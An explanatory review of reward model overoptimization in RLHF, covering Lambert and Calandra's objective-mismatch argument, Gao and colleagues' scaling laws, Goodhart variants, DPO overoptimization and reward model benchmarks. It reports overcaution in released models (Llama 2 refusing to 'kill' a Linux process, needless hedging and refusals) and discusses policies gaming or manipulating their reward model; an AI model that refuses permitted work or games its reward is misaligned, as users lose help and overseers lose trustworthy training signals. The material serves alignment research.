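# Objective mismatch and reward model overoptimization: Lambert and Calandra's argument and the evidence on it

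## What Lambert and Calandra mean by objective mismatch

Objective mismatch arises in machine learning when developers optimize one quantity in the hope of improving another that may not be correlated with it. The term comes from research on robot control. Since 2023 it has also referred to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a learned model of human preferences. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) argued that developers who use RLHF assume, without proof, that a rising score during training means a better final model.

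Nathan Lambert did a doctorate at Berkeley with Roberto Calandra as one of two advisers and later led post-training (the work that turns a text predictor into an assistant) at the Allen Institute for AI, according to MATS's profile *Nathan Lambert*. Lambert now directs the non-profit Trillium Labs. Calandra worked at Meta AI from 2018 to 2023 and has since been a full professor at TU Dresden. He heads a laboratory for robotics and learning systems there, according to TU Dresden's *Prof. Roberto Calandra*.

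### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a language model already trained to predict text. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, treats OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, from March 2022, as canonical. Developers first fine-tune the model on human-written answers. They then collect comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt with two or more answers and marks which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For a long time, the usual algorithm for this last step was proximal policy optimization (PPO).

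A reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced the RewardBench test for reward models, give the standard training rule. It treats the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another as a function of the difference between their scores, and for each comparison it minimizes the loss

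log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)),

where r_chosen is the score of the answer the annotator preferred and r_rejected the score of the other. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1. The loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.31, and the implied probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is about 73%. With the two scores swapped the loss rises to about 1.31, so training pushes the scores apart in the right direction. (Lambert and Calandra's preprint prints the difference with its sign reversed, which would train a reward model to favor the rejected answers.) Only the difference matters here. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, yet in the next step the raw score of a single answer serves as the reward.

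In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts many times in an environment, which returns the reward. RLHF has no such environment. The policy produces a whole answer, which counts as one action, the reward model returns one score, and the episode ends. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's answers have moved from the starting model's. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

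No step in this loop checks whether the answers are good. Developers check this with downstream evaluation, which tests the finished language model on exam questions (the MMLU benchmark), school mathematics (GSM8k), and chat, where people or another language model judge the answers.

Since 2022, training recipes have grown more elaborate than the original three steps. In Lambert's account, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became the centerpiece in 2025, and in 2026 developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one. But where a program cannot check the answer, training still relies heavily on language models as graders, so it still depends on an imperfect score.

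### The dynamics-model experiments of 2020

Lambert, Amos, Yadan and Calandra (2020) coined the term "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Model-based reinforcement learning divides a robot's learning between two components, a dynamics model and a controller. The dynamics model, usually a neural network, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The controller uses those predictions to compare possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Engineers train the dynamics model to maximize likelihood, the probability it assigns to the next states that actually occurred. They want high reward on the task, but that reward plays no part in training the dynamics model.

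The four authors tested how closely the two go together on a pair of standard simulated tasks. In cartpole, a moving cart has to balance a pole; in half cheetah, a two-legged body has to run. They gathered 1,000 dynamics models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah, all from an existing algorithm called PETS, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward its controller earned, averaged over ten trials. They measured likelihood on three kinds of data, with these correlations:

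| Data on which likelihood was measured | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Data gathered by the learning algorithm itself | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Points spread over all states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Lambert and colleagues write that a perfect correlation should have appeared if the usual assumptions were fully valid. An engineer needs only that better prediction usually brings better control, but even that does not hold on the widest cartpole data. The half cheetah results are harder to interpret. The correlation is lowest on expert data, where Lambert and colleagues point to a failure in early trials from which the simulated runner could not recover. They report in an appendix that the correlation rose somewhat when they computed likelihood over unbroken stretches of movement instead of shuffled single steps, so some of the weakness came from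 how they measured accuracy.

They also followed cartpole models through training. With data spread over the whole range of states, the controller's reward peaked and then declined, while the prediction error on held-out data was still slowly falling after 500 passes. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out error, as is normal practice, would have given a worse controller than choosing an earlier model.

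In their most direct test, Lambert and Calandra attacked a single cartpole dynamics model whose controller earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to the model's last layer, which held about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, and they heavily penalized any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions were similar before and after the change except at one point in the sequence. The result shows that two models can predict about equally well even though their controllers earn very different rewards. The test did not measure how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

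A more accurate model can lead to worse control for three reasons. Likelihood is an average over the data, so a network of limited size can raise it by fitting regions the task never visits while fitting the narrow path that matters for the task less well. Errors also compound, so a model that predicts one step well can drift far from the truth when the controller chains its predictions over many steps. Finally, the controller searches for high predicted reward, and a model that is wrong in a few places may predict its highest reward there. *Mismatched No More*, a paper on training the model and the policy jointly, makes this last point and adds that an inaccurate model can be harmless if the agent's behavior never exposes its errors.

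A theorem that Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote from earlier work makes the difficulty exact. It bounds the gap between the total reward a policy earns in the learned model and the total it earns in reality:

gap ≤ C · (√ε_model + 2√ε_policy), with C = √2 · γ · R_max / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_model bounds the model's average error on the states in its training data, ε_policy bounds how far the new policy departs from the one that gathered those data, R_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. Better prediction reduces only ε_model, while optimization increases ε_policy as it moves away from the old policy in search of a better one. At γ = 0.99, C is also about 14,000 times R_max, so the bound guarantees nothing useful unless both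 errors are tiny.

The 2020 paper proposes re-weighting the training loss to reduce the mismatch. Each data point's weight falls exponentially with its distance from the best known trajectory, so that training focuses on the states most relevant to the task. On cartpole this improved control when training data were scarce, but results became more variable with larger data sets. The method also requires the optimal trajectory in advance, which is not available for an unsolved task. Weighting by reward would avoid that requirement, but Lambert and colleagues expected it to favor states near the goal and neglect the movements needed to reach them.

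Later work tried many other ways to address the mismatch, and Wei and colleagues, again including Calandra, sorted 46 papers into four families. Distribution correction adjusts for training data that come from the wrong model or an outdated policy. Control-as-inference derives the objectives for both the model and the policy from one probabilistic problem. Value-equivalence requires only that the model give the right estimates of future reward. Differentiable planning passes the task objective back through the planner, so that the model and policy learn from the same signal.

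Objective mismatch matters more in some applications than in others. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes it as often acceptable on a single fixed task, where a model may safely overfit to the states its policy visits, but critical when the environment changes. A chatbot is closer to a changing environment because its users can ask it anything.

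### The argument about language models

Lambert and Calandra applied the idea to RLHF, with the reward model roughly in the place of the dynamics model. Developers train the reward model to agree with recorded comparisons but then use it as a target for optimization. The problem is harder in RLHF because open-ended conversation lacks the true reward that a robot's environment provides, which researchers can use to check everything else. It is also harder because RLHF links three parts (reward model, policy and evaluation) rather than two. The mismatch, as they define it, lies in the assumption that downstream evaluation will correlate with the reward model's score for the current policy.

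Lambert and Calandra trace objective mismatch to three causes. Reinforcement learning engineers habitually take a rising reward as proof that the model is improving. The available evaluations cover only part of what people do with the finished model. And developers assume that a reward model trained on preference comparisons is a suitable target for optimization.

Lambert and Calandra concede that ordinary language model training has a similar mismatch, because the model learns to predict single tokens while evaluators judge whole answers. But they argue that developers treat the reward in RLHF as a direct indicator of performance, and do not treat the prediction loss that way. Developers' trust in the reward is therefore part of the problem, along with the reward's flaws.

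Wrong assumptions can enter at the link between each pair of parts, but Lambert and Calandra do not give the links equal weight. The link between reward model and policy involves by far the most engineering, and they expect progress there to be most tractable. Overoptimization, the decline in true quality under continued optimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2022, occurs at this link. They argue that a reward model should be judged by whether its score tracks downstream results, not by how smoothly the score rises as the policy trains. A team that spends extra compute looking for a "stable" run with rising reward makes mismatch more likely. Lambert and Calandra think direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, reduces the problem at this link but not at the others.

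Lambert and Calandra call the link between the reward model and evaluation central to solving objective mismatch, and they found little research on it. Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on comparisons held out from training, which is the share of answer pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Lambert and Calandra say this accuracy reaches at most 60–75% in practice, where guessing would give 50%. The errors on the remaining 25–40% of pairs could come from a weak reward model or from the data. In the RewardBench paper, Lambert and colleagues attribute maximum accuracies of 60–70% on older test sets to disagreement among annotators, since a reward model can't match two people who chose different answers.

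The second version of the 2023 paper, from February 2024, never defines the "alignment ceiling" in its title. It comes closest when it calls for research into the true upper bounds on accuracy for different types of preference data. Such a bound would limit how well a reward model can predict choices. It would not by itself limit how good a policy can become, because a reward model might mispredict many close choices and still rank the important differences correctly.

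Lambert and Calandra think the link between policy and evaluation contributes least to the mismatch, though the mismatch is easiest to see there. A developer can plot reward and benchmark results during training and look for the point where they diverge. The paper's plot is only an illustration, since *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no experiments of its own. Its estimates of how much each of the three links contributes rest on the judgment of two experienced researchers, not on measurements like those of 2020.

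Lambert and Calandra cite the behavior of released models as evidence. Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program, as if the request concerned killing a living thing. OpenAI acknowledged "cases of laziness" in a version of ChatGPT, which also hedged, repeated itself and gave overlong answers. Lambert and Calandra's explanation is that the reward model gives too much reward to certain phrases, such as safety warnings, and optimization then makes them more frequent. This is plausible for hedging and needless refusals. Models also did better when users added phrases such as "take a deep breath". Lambert and Calandra count this as a sign of mismatch and predict that a solution would make such tricks unnecessary. That inference is weaker, since the phrases could help because of how the model first learned from text.

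Lambert and Calandra argue that RLHF will not deliver its potential benefits, which they describe as safe, personalized and effective models, unless researchers solve objective mismatch. In their milder conclusion, they allow that the mismatches may exist because nobody has a formal objective for human preferences, and that the present objective, given ChatGPT's success, is effective enough to deserve heavy investment. If no formal objective exists, researchers cannot train every part toward one true reward, as they could for a robot, and "solving" the mismatch can only mean bringing the parts closer together.

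Lambert and Calandra's research agenda begins with evaluating reward models, which they call the foundation of the effort. They want tests of whether a reward model gives consistent scores, withstands adversarial inputs and stays calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of text. Next, they propose better training methods, including ensembles of reward models and the probabilistic losses that had helped in robot control, and studies of why some preference data sets work better than others. They also propose using reward scores to guide what a model writes as it answers, and designing optimizers for language instead of borrowing them from older reinforcement learning. Finally, they ask for reproducible human comparisons, because developers often pick the test prompts themselves and do not publish them.

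Lambert and Calandra advise researchers to hold one part of the system fixed while they study another, for instance by keeping the evaluations constant while varying the reward model. Otherwise the parts influence one another and their scores become correlated for the wrong reasons. This separation is difficult in deployed products because companies retrain reward models on user data. Retraining lets them correct faults such as evasiveness from one version to the next, but it also adds a second feedback loop around the first.

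## How optimizing a reward model too far makes answers worse

A reward model's score is only a proxy for what people want. To measure overoptimization at the link between reward model and policy, researchers must judge the policy's answers repeatedly during optimization, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human annotators by using a model in their place. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one this gold model scored higher as the preferred answer. They held back 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then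 optimized against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

They optimized against the proxy with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, PPO changes the policy to raise that score. Gao and colleagues measured both by KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n−1)/n, using natural logarithms, so it grows slowly. A thousand samples give about 6 nats and 60,000 give about 10.

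They found these laws, where d = √KL and the starting model's gold reward is set to zero. The last three rows follow from the first by algebra.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

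The coefficient α governs the early improvement and β the later decline. Each peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which vanishes at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning it is α − β log d − β, which vanishes when log d = α/β − 1. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

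With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The gain would disappear entirely only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning can reach such divergences much more easily, because without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

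Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying various forms on their data, not by deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they think it probably fails close to the starting model. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a new experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, the same value of α fit every size, and only β changed, falling as the reward model grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved results substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't improve them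 at all.

Policy size affected overoptimization less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Because the comparison covers only two sizes, it is weak evidence that stronger policies do not exploit a reward model faster.

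Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so the same KL divergence doesn't indicate the same amount of optimization in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are erratic. One prompt in the paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. With 100, its top answer was a description of a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, its top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored that answer slightly above "A sponge".

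### Why the true score turns down

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret α and β.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for errors that raise it, so the goal's value is lower than the proxy's. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the experiment, proxy scores rose roughly linearly with d. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between that line's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

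Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches conditions in which the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favor length without limit. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in those data, and the extra length no longer makes them better. Gao and colleagues think β comes mainly from this effect.

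Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good. Padding an answer makes it longer and may raise its reward model score, but does not make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their curves.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. The language-model equivalent would be a policy that actively manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws may not hold for models strong enough to do it.

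A short calculation shows why they needed more than noise to explain the decline. Let an answer's true quality X and the reward model's error Z be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score is s = X + Z, and the expected quality of an answer with that score is

E[X | s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) = s/2.

An answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected quality of 1, and one with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. The true gain is half the gain in proxy score, but expected quality never falls as selection gets stronger. Best-of-n selection with this proxy still achieves about 71% (1/√2) of the quality gain that a perfect reward model would. Noisier scores would shrink the gain further without turning it into a loss. The measured quality curves do turn down, so at least one assumption must be false.

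The false assumption could be that errors are normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the proxy as the sum of the goal and an error, and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the error is normal. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that extreme errors are much more common, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

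Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty gives no protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. If a policy gives a small probability a to answers that the starting model writes with probability q, its KL divergence from the starting model is about a·log(a/q) nats. Suppose errors above t have probability 1/t² under the starting model. A policy that raises this probability to 5/t adds at least about 5 to the average reward. At t = 1,000 the KL divergence is only about 0.04 nats, and it shrinks toward zero as t grows. Such a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its answers are on average no better than the starting model's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, they prove that true quality can grow without limit as developers relax the penalty.

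Real reward models seem to produce light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, and most of the score distributions looked close to normal, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that would earn an extreme reward, but using the best text they found 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The scores are only indirect evidence of how the errors are distributed, but they make heavy tails a less likely explanation for the decline. Kwa and colleagues doubt the other assumption, that errors are independent of quality. It also fails under extremal Goodhart, since the errors grow as answers become less like the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues' account therefore fits the evidence best, although they inferred it from the shape of the curves and did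 not test it separately.

### How far more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), propose a rule for the gain in true reward instead. The largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

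Their argument treats optimization as picking from a pool of answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves at most K nats from a starting policy that doesn't depend on the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, whose expected reward exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(2M)). The smaller limit applies. A developer should therefore increase K in proportion to log M, because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

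To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

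A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variance, and for the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not distinguish it from a curve in √log M. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits remained good, with R² around 0.95, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The data strongly support logarithmic growth, but support the square root less firmly.

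In either form, adding data helps little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and they leave tests with human preferences and with a trained policy to future work.

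### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO seems to avoid the problem because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It relies on the fact that, in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the reward can be recovered from the best policy for that reward. The policy therefore also serves as a reward model. Up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the reward equals λ log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities of the answer under the trained and starting models and λ is the strength of the penalty.

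Lambert and Calandra expect this to reduce the mismatch between reward model and policy, but they add that it also makes each harder to study separately.

Measurements published the next year show that overoptimization still occurs after the change. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. As the KL divergence increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the models often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

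The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall in win rates is therefore better established than the exact formula.

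Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that never appear in the data. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities the policy gives to the answers in each comparison. If a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and two annotators disagree about the first two, the loss is lowest when the policy gives those two equal probability. Giving each a probability of one half achieves this, but so does moving nearly all the probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real data sets cover a tiny part of all possible answers, so the loss also allows probability to move to answers outside the data.

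These results are evidence that DPO does not close the gap between reward model and policy. Lambert and Calandra believe DPO narrows the gap, but the results don't test this because Rafailov and colleagues did not run ordinary RLHF under the same conditions.

### KL penalties and reward model ensembles

The usual safeguard in RLHF is the KL penalty, and the sources disagree about what it does. Gao and colleagues varied its strength using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given distance from the starting model, a stronger penalty raised the proxy reward but did not change the gold reward. It also made the policy settle closer to the starting model, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

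In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to reach that distance. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' result, and Lambert gives no measurements. Their experiment deserves more weight, but it covers one setup, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Whichever is right, a penalty can keep a policy from passing the point where answers start to get worse, if the developer knows roughly where that point is.

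Lambert also calls overoptimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model. That is reasonable if optimization continues without limit, but a particular training run may stop before answers start getting worse.

Another remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, in the hope that their errors cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out how much this can achieve. If J reward models have errors of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, their mean score has an error variance of

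σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging ten reward models cuts the variance of the error to a tenth if their errors are uncorrelated, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of models can cut it by more than half. Optimization can still exploit the errors that all the models share, and disagreement among the models doesn't reveal these errors because they shift every model's score by the same amount.

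Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested averaging reward models in combination with retraining the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's answers. They ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Averaging the reward models from all rounds did not significantly improve on using only the latest one, though averaging did better with larger proxies. Training a single reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best.

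Gao and colleagues had predicted that splitting a distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold reward, if α and β stayed the same and each round continued from the last policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, continuing from the last policy did badly because overoptimized policies rarely recovered. Returning to the starting model each round was safer. Gold reward then improved from round to round, with smaller gains after the third, but some overoptimization remained after the fourth whichever options they chose.

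## Whether a reward model's test score predicts the model trained on it

Lambert and Calandra put evaluating reward models first on their research agenda. With a reliable test, developers could find the best reward model without the expense of training a policy on every candidate. At the time, developers mostly relied on test comparisons from earlier RLHF projects, and several newer data sets had no test portion.

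### RewardBench

In 2024 Lambert and colleagues, without Calandra, released RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. The RewardBench paper does not cite *The Alignment Ceiling*, but it makes the same criticism that reward models get far less scrutiny than policies.

Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy, so guessing yields 50%. The 2,985 prompts fall into four sections:

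- Chat (358 prompts) mostly pairs answers from strong and weak language models.
- Chat Hard (456) includes trick pairs, in which the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different request.
- Safety (740) covers dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code and mathematics against faulty versions.

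A fifth section reuses older preference test sets and counts half as much as each of the others toward the overall score.

In one Safety item, a user wants advice on describing an assassination in a book. The chosen answer gives tips on setting the scene and building tension. The rejected answer refuses and suggests a story that promotes positive values. A reward model that scores the tips 1.3 and the refusal 0.9 gets the item right, and it would get the same credit for scores of 9 and −9. A reward model that scored the refusal higher would get the item wrong, and a policy trained on it could learn to refuse harmless requests, as Llama 2 did.

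RewardBench has 250 such prompts. Lambert and colleagues tested the implicit reward of Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a DPO-trained model. It got only 41.6% of these prompts right, but correctly preferred a refusal on 93% of one set of dangerous requests. A DPO-trained version of Google's Gemma got 92.4% of the 250 prompts right, but preferred a refusal on only 25% of the dangerous requests.

Lambert and colleagues tested over 80 models. The best open one, ArmoRM, scored 89 overall, with 97% on Chat and 77% on Chat Hard. Scores also depended heavily on where the comparisons came from. The largest Tulu 2 model trained with DPO scored 97.5% on Chat but 52.8% on the older preference sets, barely better than guessing.

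Lambert and Calandra had asked for tests of consistency, robustness and calibration, and accuracy captures little of this. RewardBench does not test whether a score stays the same when the prompt is reworded. Its trick answers test robustness to some extent, but they are the same for every reward model, whereas a policy in training finds text that its own reward model overrates. Accuracy does not measure calibration at all, because a correct ranking counts the same whether the gap between the two scores is small or large. Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores and found that their distributions differed greatly between reward models, but they could not say which shape is best for reinforcement learning. They also left open whether a higher RewardBench score leads to a better policy.

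### Tests against optimized policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with simulated preferences. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on RewardBench's answers. They then optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, and calculated

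share of gain = (gold reward using the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward using the gold model − starting gold reward).

A share of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative share means it made the answers worse. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, but these correlations are stronger than that. The experiment's design favored a high correlation, however, because the reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in label noise. Even so, proxies of similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality.

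If a proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise (the regressional form of Goodhart's law), accuracy would fully determine how much of the proxy's gain is real. Wen and colleagues solved for this relation numerically, but it also has a simple closed form:

real share of the gain = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½)).

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain would be real, and at 60%, only about a tenth would be. Not all of the best-of-n results followed this curve. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as n grew, but with another it clearly declined for almost every proxy, including some of similar accuracy. Accuracy alone was therefore not enough to identify which reward models were prone to overoptimization.

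Wen and colleagues also looked for better predictors. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only from 0.64 to 0.67. Expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, had almost no predictive value, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is evidence against calibration, one of the measures Lambert and Calandra wanted, at least in its standard form. For PPO, the most informative test pairs matched a very good answer with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy toward highly rated answers, so the reward model's mistakes on those answers matter most.

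Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgements instead of a gold model. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 answers from the starting model. They paired the top answer, as the chosen one, with another drawn at random, as the rejected one, and trained the copy on these pairs with DPO. They then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, and collected 12,190 votes over six days.

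Among these top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies. The best policy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. Reward model size did not predict policy scores either. A reward model with 7 billion parameters led to a score of 1204, while the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family led to 1173.

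Nine models from the top of a leaderboard are a small sample with a narrow range of scores, so the negative correlation could be partly due to chance. The experiment also used only one starting model, and DPO rather than PPO. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who picks a reward model by its leaderboard rank.

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from 16,038 human votes and 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena results best, and they report a correlation of 0.77. Weighting each reward model's weakest categories more heavily raised it to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness in its reward model. These figures are probably optimistic, since Frick and colleagues compared many measures on the same nine models, and both the benchmark votes and the final votes came from Chatbot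 Arena. But they suggest that accuracy can be informative when the test comparisons resemble the final judgements.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the scores have low variance over the policy's own answers, meaning that the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

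Suppose a policy gives three answers with equal probability, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Middling | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Bad | −1 | −0.01 | 0 |

A orders all three pairs correctly, while B gets one pair wrong. In the simplest form of policy gradient training, each step changes an answer's log-weight (the quantity that sets its probability) by the answer's probability times the gap between its score and the average score. So the good answer's log-weight rises by 0.0033 under A and by 0.33 under B. After one step of size 1, the policy's expected true quality rises from 0 to about 0.002 with A and 0.127 with B, which means the less accurate reward model produces about 57 times as much improvement.

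Multiplying A's scores by 100 would solve the problem in this example, and developers commonly rescale rewards. But rescaling may not help if a reward model's scores differ greatly only between answers that the policy almost never writes. The scores can then vary widely over a broad collection of text and still be almost equal for the answers that occur in training.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. This applies to both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is.

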